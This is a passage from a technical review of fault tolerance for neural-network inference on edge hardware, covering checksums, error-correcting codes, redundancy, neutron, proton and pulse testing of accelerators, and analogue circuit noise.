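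If the program only needs to detect an error, one comparison is enough. The sum of all entries in C should be 4 × 11 + 6 × 15 = 134, but it is 138. *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (Kosaian and Rashmi, 2021) uses this simpler check. The row sums of B depend only on the weights, so the developer can calculate them once in advance.

Calculating them in advance also lets the check detect later errors in the weights. If the 5 in B becomes 13, the entries of C add up to 166 instead of 134. The check misses an input that was already wrong when the program summed the columns of A. It also doesn't cover activation functions, which the program has to calculate twice or protect in another way.

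If one entry is 4 too high and another is 4 too low, the errors cancel out and the total stays correct. When several entries are wrong, the row and column sums may reveal a problem without showing which entries to correct. *Thinking Inside the Box* reports that faults in tensor processing units exposed to particle beams corrupted rectangular regions of the output. Repeating the multiplication is therefore safer than trying to correct single entries.

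The check has to accept small differences because the device rounds its results. If every number in A is 1.1 times as large, the exact entries of C are 20.9, 24.2, 47.3 and 55.0, with a total of 147.4. A device that rounds each entry to a whole number gets a total of 147. Four rounded entries can be off by up to 2 in total, so the check has to tolerate a difference of 2, and more for larger matrices. It can therefore miss real errors about as large as the tolerance.

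Integer sums are exact unless they overflow, so checks on 8-bit hardware need no tolerance for rounding error if they compare the sums before rescaling. In *TR-ABFT*, Hua, Bai and colleagues propose checksums for each tile of a quantised network running on a spacecraft's neural processor.

The check needs little arithmetic. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, while adding the entries of A and C takes about two million additions. The measured delay is larger than the arithmetic alone would cause because the GPU also has to move data. Kosaian and Rashmi compared two versions on a T4, a server GPU, using 16-bit arithmetic. The first checks the whole matrix at once, while in the second each GPU thread checks its own small part, which takes more arithmetic but no extra memory traffic.

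Choosing the faster version for each layer reduced the added time from 17% to 4.6% in a small network that filters video, and from 5.3% to 3.5% in the much larger Wide-ResNet-50. Repeating the multiplication in every thread added more than 70% to the running time for the largest matrices. These figures cover only the layers that multiply matrices, and a Jetson has a different balance between arithmetic and memory speed.

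### Error-correcting codes

A matrix checksum protects a calculation, while an error-correcting code (ECC) protects stored bits. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) describes the common Hamming code. Its check bits occupy positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the data bits fill the other positions. Each check bit has a group of data bits and is set so that the number of 1s in the group, including the check bit, is even. A data bit belongs to the groups whose check-bit positions add up to its own, so the bit at position 6 belongs to groups 2 and 4.

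For example, the data bits 1011 go into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The check bits at positions 1, 2 and 4 are then 0, 1 and 0, and the stored word is 0110011. If the bit at position 6 flips, groups 2 and 4 each contain an odd number of 1s. Since 2 + 4 = 6, the memory flips the bit at position 6 back.

This code fails when two bits flip. If the bits at positions 3 and 5 flip, groups 2 and 4 are again odd, so the memory changes the bit at position 6, which was correct. Many memories therefore add one more check bit for the whole word. A single flip makes the total number of 1s odd, while two flips leave it even, so the memory can report a double error instead of changing a third bit. Three flips usually give the same check results as one, so the memory may add a fourth error.

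A 64-bit word needs eight check bits for this, or 12.5% more memory. The check bits can flip too, which raises the share of words with two or more flips from 13.5% to 16.2% at p = 1%. The last column of the next table shows this calculation, which assumes independent flips, for the 5.5 million 8-bit weights of the CIFAR-10 classifier that Stutz and colleagues used.

| Bit error rate p | Words with two or more flips | Expected number in the classifier |
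|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.2% | 112,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.24% | 1,700 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.00000026% | 0.002 |

At a bit error rate of p = 10⁻⁶, ECC corrects almost all of the about 44 flipped weight bits. At p = 1%, it leaves errors in more than 100,000 words, so a memory run at very low voltage needs a stronger code or a classifier that tolerates more errors.

Rare flips can also accumulate until one word contains two. A scrubber prevents this by regularly reading the memory, correcting single errors and writing the result back. *Trikarenos* (2024) reports that a scrubber corrected all faults in the ECC-protected memory of a 28 nm processor chip during neutron and proton tests.

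Error-correcting codes (ECC) protect stored data but not the circuits that calculate with it. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested GPUs in a neutron beam and report that ECC cut silent errors in matrix multiplication about tenfold. Most of the errors it removed affected a single value or a line of values, while errors that corrupted whole blocks remained.

The errors that remain with ECC on are more dangerous for a neural network. On a Tesla K40, 8% of silent errors in YOLOv1, an older object detector, were critical without ECC, compared with 61% with it. The paper is ambiguous about how much YOLOv1's total error rate fell, but critical errors rose on either reading. They rose from 8 to about 13 per 100 original errors if the total rate fell to 21% of its original value, or to about 48 if it fell by 21%.

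Crashes also became up to 30% more frequent, because the GPU stops the program when it finds a double error it can't correct. A crash is often better than a silent error because a watchdog can handle it, but the device has to tolerate the interruption.

### Codes hidden in the weights

A device without ECC memory can store check bits in the weights themselves. In 2019, Oak Ridge National Laboratory described a way to do this with 8-bit weights. The top two bits of an integer between −64 and 63 are equal, so one can hold a check bit, and the device can restore the original bit by copying the other. If at least seven of every eight weights lie in this range, each group of eight has room for the seven check bits of a code that corrects one error. Special training keeps enough weights within the range. *Value-aware Parity Insertion ECC for Fault-tolerant Deep Neural Network* later described a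 method that doesn't need this training.

Stronger codes take up much more space. *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* (2024) notes that the check bits can outnumber the data bits, and that many weight errors don't affect the result. It therefore makes sense to protect only the bits that affect the result most.

Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, do this in three steps:

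1. They flip bits in one layer at a time to find the layers where errors reduce accuracy most.
2. They protect the top three to five bits of each weight in those layers with a code that corrects up to 12 errors. It uses 88 check bits for every 48 data bits.
3. They hide the check bits in the lowest bits of the less sensitive layers, so the model takes up no extra memory.

A ResNet-18 with about 19% of its weights protected kept 94.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at p = 6% and 93.1% at p = 12%, compared with about 95% without errors. When errors came in bursts at p = 6%, the method preserved 97% of the original accuracy on average, compared with 94% for the best earlier code and 58% for value-aware parity insertion.

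These tests assume that errors occur only in the protected layers and not in the layers that hold the check bits, which make up about four fifths of this ResNet-18. A device that runs its whole memory at low voltage would not meet that condition. If check bits could flip too, a 136-bit code word would contain an average of 16 errors at p = 12%, more than the code can correct. The result is therefore evidence about devices with one unreliable memory and one reliable one. The comparison with the earlier codes is also less exact because they used different reference networks.

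The team also designed a circuit that checks weights on their way from memory to the multipliers. It uses a simpler code whose check bits replace the lowest bit of 14 out of every 16 weights. In a circuit design for a 45 nm process, the checker detected every single-bit flip, added 0.41% to the accelerator's area and 0.63% to its dynamic power, and caused no delay. It only reports errors and leaves correction to software. Such a circuit must be built into the chip during manufacturing, so the software methods are more relevant for a Raspberry Pi or Edge TPU.

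*Repair Brain Damage* (2026) proposes a code that works on real numbers instead of bits, as matrix checksums do.

### Repeating the computation

Running the same input twice on one device doubles the computing time and reveals most one-off faults. It misses persistent ones, because both runs use the same wrong weights. Loading a separate copy of the weights for the second run avoids this problem but takes twice the memory.

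Kučerák and colleagues recommend using separate accelerators to catch small errors that reference images are likely to miss. Comparing the answers from two devices can reveal a disagreement, and a majority vote among three can overrule one wrong answer. If each device is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two of the three are wrong in 0.03% of cases.

That advantage disappears if persistent errors accumulate. If each device has a 10% chance of holding a corrupted model, at least two of three are corrupted in 2.8% of cases. Garrett found that errors in the Edge TPU's on-chip memory can compromise hardware redundancy, and accumulation is a likely reason. Devices that vote should therefore reload their weights regularly. Each also needs its own copy of the model file, because an error in a shared file would reach all of them.

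Triplicating every neuron's calculation adds about 200% to the computation. In tests by Esposito and colleagues, this masked every single weight flip, because each neuron had independent copies of its weights. Triplication was less reliable against tile errors, which can corrupt more than one copy. On LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, accuracy with triplication fell from 98% to 75% at the highest error rate, while Adaptive Clipper lost half a percentage point between the lowest and highest rates.

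Repeating only the most sensitive part takes less time. If one layer takes 5% of the computing time, running it twice adds about 5%, plus the time to compare the two results. In a vision transformer, the first stage is a natural candidate because errors there are especially likely to change the predicted class.

### Matching the protection to the fault

The table gives the cheapest protection with supporting evidence for each kind of fault.

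| Fault | Protection | Added cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash or hang | Watchdog and restart | Almost none until a fault occurs | Electromagnetic pulses on a USB accelerator |
| Corrupted model with mostly wrong answers | Reference images, then a reload | 1% of computing time for one image per 100 inputs | The same pulse tests confirmed that reloading works |
| Persistent errors in an Edge TPU's weights | Periodic reload | Depends on the interval | Neutron tests |
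| Rare flips in memory | ECC with a scrubber | 12.5% more memory for 64-bit words | Neutron and proton tests |
| Frequent flips in weights, p near 1% | Weight clipping during training | No extra time when running | Software tests, including measured error maps |
| Huge activations in floating-point networks | Ranger | Up to 7.5% more computing time, estimated | Simulated faults |
| Wrong values in a matrix product | Matrix checksum, then a repeat | 3.5% and 4.6% more time in two networks | Arithmetic guarantee for one wrong value; time measured on a server GPU |
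| Small errors that other checks miss | Two devices to detect them, three to outvote them | One or two extra devices | Recommended after the pulse tests, but not tested there |

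## Testing the physical device

Software fault injection inserts errors directly, so it can't show how often a device makes errors or which circuits cause them. In a physical test, the tester disturbs the real hardware while the classifier runs, then compares its outputs with correct ones. The table compares three ways of doing this.

| | Particle beam | Electromagnetic pulse | Lowered voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
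| Equipment | Booked time at a research facility | A pulse generator, a small coil and a positioning stage | An adjustable voltage regulator |
| Cost | Highest | Much lower | Lowest, if the board's regulator is adjustable |
| What it reproduces | Natural particle strikes | Brief disturbances in one part of the chip | Weak memory cells and late signals |
| Does it give a failure rate for normal use? | Yes, after scaling | No | Only for a device that will run at that voltage |

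Kučerák and colleagues tested the Neural Compute Stick 2 with pulses and estimate that a pulse costs several orders of magnitude less than neutron testing. They caution that pulses show how a device responds to faults, not how often faults occur in use. Researchers can estimate that rate from a beam test because physicists know how many neutrons reach the ground naturally.

### How a beam test works

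Many of the tests below took place at ChipIR, a beamline at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in the UK. Its neutrons span a range of energies similar to that of the neutrons cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. About 13 neutrons per cm² reach the ground each hour, while ChipIR delivers about 3.5 million per cm² each second. The beam is therefore about a billion times as intense, and one minute in it equals roughly 1,840 years of natural exposure.

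A test of an accelerator with a separate host computer works as follows:

1. Place the accelerator in the beam and its host outside it. Bodmann, Saveriano and colleagues (2024), in *Neutrons Sensitivity of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies on EdgeAI Accelerators*, kept a Raspberry Pi 4 two metres from the beam, where few neutrons reach it. Any error then comes from the accelerator.
2. With the beam off, run the classifier on a fixed set of inputs and store the raw scores on the host.
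3. Turn on the beam, run the same inputs in a loop and compare each output with the stored one. A watchdog timer detects crashes and hangs.
4. Add up the fluence, which is the number of neutrons per cm² that hit the device while it was computing. Time spent loading inputs or rebooting doesn't count.
5. After each error, reload the model, so that one corrupted weight doesn't count as hundreds of separate errors.

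Errors in a beam test must be rare enough that two neutrons almost never disturb the same inference. This practically never happens in natural conditions, so a test in which it happened often would exaggerate the damage. Rech Junior, Malde and colleagues (2022), in *High Energy and Thermal Neutrons Sensitivity of Google Tensor Processing Units*, chose the flux and input sizes to avoid it. In their most error-prone networks, the beam corrupted an output about once every five seconds. If an inference took 20 ms, about one in 230 would be wrong, but only one in 110,000 would contain two independent errors.

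A beam can be too strong for testing. At a reactor in Grenoble with a flux of almost two billion neutrons per cm² per second, the team could test only the smallest program. The accelerators under test also stopped working after a few hours, probably from accumulated radiation damage. The team solved both problems by moving the device about 3 cm from the centre of the beam, to a spot where the flux was over 100 times lower.

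### From beam errors to a failure rate

The number of errors divided by the fluence gives the cross-section. This is the area of an imaginary target that would produce an error whenever a neutron hit it. Multiplying it by the natural flux gives errors per hour, and multiplying again by a billion gives the FIT rate, the expected number of failures per billion device-hours:

FIT = (errors / fluence) × 13 × 10⁹

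For example, 77 errors at a fluence of 10¹⁰ neutrons per cm² give a cross-section of 7.7 × 10⁻⁹ cm² and a rate of 100 FIT. At ChipIR, this test would take about 48 minutes. With 77 errors, the 95% margin is about ±22%.

A board with a rate of 100 FIT would average one error about every 1,140 years. But 10,000 such boards running all year accumulate 87.6 million hours, so the fleet would have about nine errors a year.

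The figure of 13 neutrons is for sea level, and the flux rises with altitude. The figure also leaves out thermal neutrons, which have lost most of their energy in collisions. Rech Junior and colleagues found that the cross-sections of two networks on the Edge TPU were 23 and 36 times smaller for thermal neutrons than for fast ones. The number of thermal neutrons depends on the device's surroundings, so no single conversion to FIT works everywhere.

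### Convolutional networks on the Coral Edge TPU

Rech Junior and colleagues exposed four Coral USB accelerators to the ChipIR beam for 241 hours, equivalent to about 30 million years of exposure at ground level. The table shows the four networks they took from Google without retraining. Two classify whole images, and the other two also locate objects. The FIT rates come from applying the formula to the measured cross-sections.

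| Network | Task | Silent corruptions | Critical share | Critical corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V4 | Classify | 235 FIT | 0.06% | 0.14 FIT |
| ResNet-50 | Classify | 219 FIT | 0.11% | 0.24 FIT |
| MobileNet V2 | Locate and classify | 716 FIT | 0.69% | 4.9 FIT |
| MobileDet | Locate and classify | 713 FIT | 4.73% | 34 FIT |

The paper gives about 270 FIT for ResNet-50, but the cross-sections it reports work out to between 219 and 247. For the networks that locate objects, "critical" errors include those that change the number of objects or greatly shift their positions. These networks output coordinates as well as scores, so an error can be critical in more ways.

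For the two classifiers, a neutron changed the predicted class in about one of every thousand corrupted outputs. At 0.24 FIT, a fleet of 10,000 accelerators running ResNet-50 would produce one wrong class from neutrons about every 48 years. The measured share for each classifier is imprecise, however. If the beam time was divided evenly among the 16 programs tested, Inception's 0.06% represents only two or three events. ResNet-50 needed about 25 minutes of beam time to produce 100 corrupted outputs, but would need 16 days to produce 100 changed classes.

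Tests of single convolutions help explain why so few errors were critical. Usually only one value in the output matrix was wrong, and in 91% of the corrupted outputs the wrong value was off by exactly one. If neutrons flipped bits in the eight-bit output values uniformly at random, only an eighth of the errors would be that small. Simulating errors as uniform bit flips in activations therefore exaggerates the damage on this chip.

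The later beam tests in *Thinking Inside the Box* focused more on rectangular blocks of errors. A software injector tuned to those patterns predicted the chips' FIT rates to within a factor of 1.7 on average.

Retraining MobileNet V2 to recognise 14 classes of object instead of 90 cut its corruption rate from 716 to between 408 and 429 FIT. Rech Junior and colleagues therefore suggest training a network only on the classes that the application needs. But a version with two classes of pet had a rate of about 600 FIT, so the number of classes can't be the only cause.

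### Vision transformers on the Coral Edge TPU

Coelho and colleagues tested vision transformers on four Edge TPUs, each connected to its own Raspberry Pi 4. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, a step called patch embedding. Units called attention heads then compare the patches with one another. The team tested six complete models, four basic building blocks and eight parts of larger models, for a total of 18 configurations and 266 hours of testing.

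The paper equates this with 258 billion years of natural exposure, but at its reported flux of 3.5 million neutrons per cm² per second, 266 hours correspond to about 258 billion *hours*, or 29 million years.

ViT-16, which has 16 attention heads, had 5.3 times the silent-corruption rate of ViT-8, which has eight. The heads in ViT-16 are also twice as large, but size made little difference in separate tests of single heads, so Coelho and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the number of heads. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, because three EfficientFormer models, which combine attention with other kinds of layer, had about the same rate as ViT-16 with only eight heads.

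ViT-16 may be a better choice than the smaller ViT-8, because without radiation it classified 97% of images correctly and ViT-8 classified 93%. Even at 1,000 FIT, a device would produce one corrupted output in 114 years of continuous running, so ViT-8's lower rate of radiation-induced errors would matter only where radiation is far more intense than at ground level.

Few corruptions changed the predicted class, and when one did, the correct class was still among the five highest-scoring classes. Crashes were rarer than silent corruptions, partly because the accelerator's drivers run on the host, outside the beam.

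To find out which errors change the predicted class, the team ran parts of the models separately in the beam and saved their corrupted outputs. They then inserted these outputs into the complete models in software. Errors in a transformer layer were the most frequent but rarely changed the class. Errors in patch embedding changed it in about 15% of cases in ViT-8 and 20% in ViT-16. One reason is that every later layer uses the result of patch embedding. Another is that patch embedding, unlike the other layers, does not add its result to a copy of its input, which would dilute an error.

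CCT, a model that builds its patches with overlapping convolutions, had a corruption rate 1.7 times lower than ViT-8's. Neighbouring patches share some information, so an error in one patch destroys less information.

The paper describes a loop that compares every output and then continues with the next image, but it doesn't state whether a series of wrong outputs from one corrupted weight counts as one error or many. This could affect all these rates. If each wrong output counted separately, models that keep more weights on the chip would look worse than they are.

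### A controller instead of a classifier

Errors on the same chip can do much more harm when the program isn't a classifier. Bodmann and colleagues used the chip to run networks that control simulated walking robots. The error rate reached 176 FIT, with 114 from silent corruptions and 62 from crashes. That is similar to the rates for the convolutional classifiers, but about 82% of the silent corruptions in a two-legged walker and 83% of those in a humanoid made the robot stop early, usually because it fell.

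A classifier discards small errors when it picks the highest score, but a controller sends its numbers straight to the joints, so a small error changes the robot's movement, its next position and the network's next input. The four-legged "Half Cheetah" always completed its run, though usually at the wrong speed. The paper's conclusion contradicts this result by listing Half Cheetah among the robots that fall.

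Most of the errors in the experiment probably arose during computation rather than while the weights sat idle in memory. The Edge TPU kept its weights in memory while the host simulated the robot's movement, which took up to 80% of the time, but the team counted only the neutrons that arrived while the chip was computing. If most errors had arisen in idle memory, the measured error rate would therefore have been several times higher with the simulation than without it. The two rates differed by less than 43%.

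### FPGA boards running Linux

On a single-board computer, the classifier shares its chip and memory with an operating system such as Linux, so a radiation beam can stop the operating system as well as corrupt the classifier's output.

In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) exposed an Ultra96-V2 board to protons. The board combines ARM processor cores with an FPGA, which ran a ResNet-20 classifier on ten small photographs. The board's 2 GB of DRAM had no error correction. Protons are often used to test electronics meant for space, and the conversion at 13 neutrons per cm² per hour does not apply to them.

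The program or Linux stopped seven times. Restarting the program fixed two of these failures, a reboot or board reset fixed four, and the other ended after the team turned off the beam and switched the power off and on. There were also two silent corruptions. In the longer one, the classifier labelled 61 images correctly and then labelled the next 39 "bird", although none of the ten photographs shows a bird.

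Nothing else looked wrong during those 39 answers. They arrived at the normal interval of 23 to 24 ms, the program reported no error, and the system log contained no related message. A memory test had passed just before, but it covered only 0.5% of the DRAM. The error appeared to end when the test program reloaded the FPGA and the model on schedule. The next run failed to finish, so the reload may not have removed the cause.

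All nine events began under a wide beam that covered the main chip, the DRAM and other parts of the board. None occurred under a narrow beam aimed at the main chip, although the narrow beam delivered slightly more protons during the monitored periods. This suggests that the chip isn't the only weak point. The evidence is limited because every wide-beam run came after the narrow-beam runs, when the board had already absorbed more radiation. The probability of getting such a one-sided result by chance ranges from 1.6% to 46%, depending on how one counts the ambiguous failures.

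Other boards failed in different proportions. Agiakatsikas and colleagues ran the image classifier ResNet-50 on a ZCU102 board under neutrons in *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation* (2023). Memon and colleagues list the outcomes of its 5,985 runs:

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,964 | 49.5% |
| Tolerable corruption | 2,886 | 48.2% |
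| Critical corruption | 46 | 0.8% |
| Crash | 89 | 1.5% |

Crashes outnumbered wrong classifications by about two to one in the ZCU102 test, and by more in the Ultra96-V2 test. The Ultra96-V2 test recorded only the winning class, so it could not detect errors that corrupted the output without changing that class. About half the runs in the ZCU102 test contained an error. Either several faults often hit the same run or some faults lasted from one run to the next, so the proportions of each outcome may not describe the effect of a single fault.

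On a more protected system, wrong outputs instead outnumbered hangs. Memon and colleagues cite a neutron test by Sabogal and colleagues in which a similar chip produced 25 wrong outputs and one hang in 75,527 runs. That board had error correction in its DRAM and regularly repaired part of the FPGA's configuration.

### Jetson and Raspberry Pi boards

A 2025 neutron test by Badia and colleagues compared vision transformers with convolutional networks on a Jetson. According to Memon and colleagues, wrong outputs persisted when the board's main memory, which is outside the main chip, was in the beam. A test that irradiates only the processor could therefore miss the errors that last longest.

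*Proton evaluation of single event effects in the NVIDIA GPU Orin SoM* (2024) examined a newer module, the Jetson Orin NX. The study used the error-reporting hardware in the module's ARM processor to trace interruptions to the processor cores, the GPU or the surrounding circuits. The paper reports that nobody had previously observed radiation errors inside an embedded GPU this way. The abstract mentions no classifier, so the study is better evidence about which components fail than about misclassification.

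In *Where Linux Breaks Under Radiation*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2025) tested the operating system in detail by exposing a Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W and two other Linux boards to protons. The boards ran a stress test that kept the processor, memory and storage busy, rather than a classifier. The team replaced each board's computing module with an unused one after a set fluence so that accumulated damage would not distort the results.

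They recorded 133 Linux failures on the three boards. On the Pi and an FPGA board, 67 to 78% of failures started in the parts of Linux that manage memory and drive peripherals. On the third board, an NXP i.MX 8M Plus, about 90% involved the built-in flash storage. But that board's flash was in the beam, while the Pi's microSD card was outside it, so the difference doesn't show that storage is safer on a Pi.

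The stress test also detected six silent data errors on the Pi. These can't be divided into tolerable and critical errors because the stress test doesn't output a predicted class that an error could change. Rajappa and colleagues ran neural-network arithmetic on a Raspberry Pi 4 under neutron irradiation, but their test produced too few errors for a reliable rate.

Given these results, crashes and hangs are the first failures to plan for on a Pi that runs a classifier on its own processor. With a Coral accelerator attached, the Pi can still fail independently. The beam tests of the Edge TPU deliberately excluded the Pi, so their FIT rates cover only part of the combined system.

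### A neuromorphic processor

In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026) tested a neuromorphic processor, ODIN, in the neutron beam at ChipIR while it classified handwritten digits. ODIN runs a spiking neural network, whose neurons exchange brief pulses instead of numbers. The team built it on an FPGA that stores its configuration in flash memory, which neutrons rarely disturb, so most errors should come from the processor's working memory and logic. They also triplicated the circuits that communicate with the host.

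In runs of about 20 minutes, accuracy stayed near 82% whether the weights were fixed or kept adjusting during the run. In two of six runs of about four hours, accuracy suddenly dropped by a large amount.

Flipped weights alone probably don't explain the drops. The network used only 10,240 of the 262,144 bits in its weight memory, and about three of the used bits flipped per hour in the beam. Roughly a dozen flips in four hours would be more likely to cause a slow decline. Nijsink and colleagues suspect faults in other parts of the processor. All six long runs used the version that adjusts its weights, so a fault might also have misdirected the learning. Long runs with fixed weights could have tested this, but the team had no beam time left.

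They also simulated much longer exposures, using the measured flip rate. After repeated periods equivalent to 120 hours in the beam, learning tended to preserve more accuracy than keeping the weights fixed. The evidence for this benefit comes only from simulated flips in the weight memory, and the sudden drops in accuracy in the beam suggest that the simulation omits an important kind of fault.

The flips measured on this processor give a natural bit error rate. The whole weight memory had 492 flips at a fluence of 1.18 × 10¹¹ neutrons per cm². Dividing the flips by the fluence and the number of bits gives a cross-section of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ cm² per bit, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ flips per bit per year at ground level. A classifier with 44 million weight bits, such as the one Stutz and colleagues used, would have one flip about every 12.5 years in the same kind of memory. Other chips have different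 rates, but in this memory the fraction of bits flipped in a year would be more than five million times smaller than the 1% error rates of low-voltage SRAM.

### Electromagnetic pulses on the Neural Compute Stick 2

A neutron beam hits the whole chip, while a pulse from a small coil disturbs one area at a chosen moment. In their pulse tests on the Neural Compute Stick 2, Kučerák and colleagues ran 256 trials at one sensitive spot for each combination of three image classifiers and two timings. In each trial, they loaded the model and had it classify 512 photographs. They delivered one pulse either one second after the classifier started or one second before, while the stick was idle with the model loaded.

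| Outcome | ResNet-18: running | ResNet-18: idle | ResNet-50: running | ResNet-50: idle | VGG-11: running | VGG-11: idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measured change | 57% | 68% | 48% | 54% | 25% | 36% |
| Mild change in accuracy | 0.4% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 16% | 23% |
| Collapse until reload | 24% | 18% | 31% | 27% | 19% | 29% |
| Hang | 19% | 13% | 19% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

"No measured change" means accuracy shifted by at most one percentage point, or about five photographs, so this row can include a few wrong answers. "Collapse" means accuracy fell below 5%, compared with over 70% normally. Some collapses occurred when the stick was pulsed while idle, which shows that a pulse can damage the stored model or settings as well as a calculation in progress.

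The team recorded the full outputs of 22 collapses. In 12, the scores reached the limits of the number format and every image received the same class, much like the run of "birds" on the Ultra96-V2. In the other ten, the scores looked normal in size and the answers varied, but only about 23% matched the intact model's. A check on the size of the scores would miss these ten cases, and a check with a single reference image would miss them roughly one time in four.

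The choice of model affected the results, but the models had no stable ranking. VGG-11 hung about twice as often as the ResNets when running, but least often when idle. ResNet-50's collapse rate while running was 7 percentage points higher than ResNet-18's, but with 256 trials each, that difference could be due to chance.

In a separate test with ResNet-50, queuing several images for the stick at once instead of sending them one at a time raised the share of hangs from about 25% to 48%. Developers should therefore test the accelerator with the software settings the finished product will use.

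Such sensitive spots are rare. When the team aimed at 2,750 random positions with the stick idle, only three pulses caused a clear collapse. The results at a fixed setting were repeatable, with ten collapses in 64 trials on each of two days. However, all the measurements come from one stick, and others may have different sensitive spots and rates. The team also ran no equally long series without pulses.

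### Lowering the supply voltage

Lowering the voltage directly tests a device that is meant to run at low voltage to save energy. It is less suitable as a substitute for a particle beam, because low voltage makes the same weak cells and slow circuits fail repeatedly, while particles strike at random.

The test starts at the rated voltage with a fixed clock speed, and lowers the voltage in small steps. At each step, the developer runs the test set and compares the raw scores with the stored ones. The important results are the voltages at which:

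- the first score changes, which marks the end of the error-free margin
- accuracy begins to fall
- the device crashes or hangs

The point at which a classifier loses accuracy and the point at which its circuit hangs can be far apart or almost the same. On the FPGA board that Tahmasivand and colleagues tested, the circuit began to hang before the classifier's accuracy had clearly fallen.

Kučerák and colleagues cite a 2020 study of commercial FPGAs by Khoshavi and colleagues, which found that some layers of a network were more sensitive to reduced voltage than others. A test with one small model therefore doesn't establish a safe voltage for another model on the same board.

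GPUs also have an error-free margin, and part of it covers the voltage noise and heat that Papadimitriou and colleagues describe. A test of a Jetson module should therefore run the real classifier at full load and at the highest temperature expected in use.

The apparent margin also depends on how long each step lasts. By the 3/n rule, after 10,000 error-free inferences the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 32 wrong outputs an hour at 30 images per second. Showing that the device makes less than one error a day at that speed takes about 7.8 million error-free inferences, or three days at a single voltage.

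## Measuring noise in analogue circuits

Digital hardware at its rated settings rarely makes errors, but analogue circuits make small ones all the time. These errors affect only the sensor readings on a digital board, but they affect every layer of the classifier in an analogue array.

### The sensor and its converter

An amplifier enlarges the weak voltage from a microphone or electrode, and an ADC converts it to a number. Engineers usually express the noise of both circuits as input-referred noise, the voltage at the amplifier's input that would cause the same disturbance. If the amplifier multiplies the signal by 1,000, then 1 mV of noise at the ADC is equivalent to 1 μV at the amplifier's input.

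An ADC with step Δ adds a typical rounding error of Δ/√12, just as rounding a weight does. A 12-bit ADC that covers 3.3 V has steps of 0.8 mV and a rounding error of 0.23 mV, or 0.23 μV at the input of this amplifier. Independent noise sources combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the amplifier contributes 2 μV, the total is 2.01 μV, so a finer ADC would hardly reduce the noise.

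The effective number of bits expresses all this noise as the resolution of an ideal converter. *Non-Volatile Memory Array Based Quantization- and Noise-Resilient LSTM Neural Networks* (2020) gives the standard formula:

effective bits = (SNR − 1.76) / 6.02

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. An ideal 12-bit ADC reaches 74 dB with a sine wave that fills its range. If a real one reaches only 50 dB, it has about 8 effective bits, and the last four bits of each reading are mostly noise.

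The amount of noise a classifier tolerates depends on its task. *Neural Recording Power Optimization Through Machine Learning Guided Resolution Reconfiguration* (2025) describes tests with a simulated amplifier and ADC. A classifier that recognised hand gestures from muscle signals kept its 95% accuracy with up to 2 μV of added noise. A seizure detector that used brain signals tolerated 32 μV of added noise before its F1 score, which reflects both missed seizures and false alarms, fell by 0.1.

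Tests with real front-end noise are harder to find. *SPIRIT* (2024) played recorded signals through the analogue inputs of a seizure-prediction chip, which classified them as they arrived. The converter's noise floor was 170 nV/√Hz, or 1.7 μV over a 100 Hz bandwidth if the noise is equally strong at all frequencies. The chip is custom and has its own amplifiers, so the result doesn't carry over to a Raspberry Pi with a separate converter.

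The closest test on an embedded board is *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026), which ran three object detectors on a Jetson Nano with deliberately degraded inputs and measured power, memory use and temperature. Testing with such inputs does not measure how much noise the board's own sensor adds.

A developer can measure the noise in an analogue circuit by holding the input at a constant voltage, or covering the camera, and taking the standard deviation of several thousand readings. Adding the recorded fluctuations to clean test inputs then shows how the noise affects accuracy. Recorded noise is better for this than computer-generated noise because real circuits also pick up regular patterns, such as hum from the power supply. A covered camera misses the part of the noise that grows with brightness, so a second recording of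 an evenly lit surface is useful.

### One multiplication through an analogue array

Most of the measurements below come from phase-change memory. Each device contains a small volume of material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when amorphous. Current pulses set the conductance by changing how much of the material is crystalline. Two devices usually encode each weight, one for positive values and the other for negative.

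*Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Luquin, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) describes an array with 512 rows and 512 columns. The array encodes each input as the length of a voltage pulse rather than its height, so the circuit at the end of each column measures total charge.

Suppose the weight is 0.6, the input is 0.5 and the largest conductance is 25 microsiemens (μS). The target conductance is then 15 μS, which gives a current of 3 microamperes at 0.2 V. If the longest pulse lasts 127 nanoseconds, the pulse for this input should last 63.5 nanoseconds, which gives a charge of 190.5 femtocoulombs (fC). The table adds one error at a time, using plausible values from several chips.

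| Stage | What happens in the example | Charge | Do repeated reads average it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input conversion | The pulse length rounds to 64 ns | 192.0 fC | No |
| Programming error | The device ends up at 15.9 μS | 203.5 fC | No |
| Drift | After a day, it has fallen to 10.5 μS | 134.4 fC | No |
| Read noise | In this read, it acts like 10.3 μS | 131.8 fC | Yes |
| Voltage lost along wires | The device receives 0.19 V | 125.2 fC | No |
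| Output conversion | The ADC rounds the column's total | Off by up to half a step | Only the ADC's own random noise |

**Programming error.** Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, model a programmed conductance as

G = W × G_max / W_max + δG

where W is the weight, W_max is the largest weight in the layer and G_max is the largest usable conductance. The error δG follows a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero. The IBM team programmed 10,000 devices to each of 11 levels and measured them about 25 seconds later. The standard deviation stayed below 1.2 μS, with a median of 0.94 μS. That is 3.8% of the 25 μS range, close to the typical rounding error of a 4-bit weight. These measurements also include some read noise.

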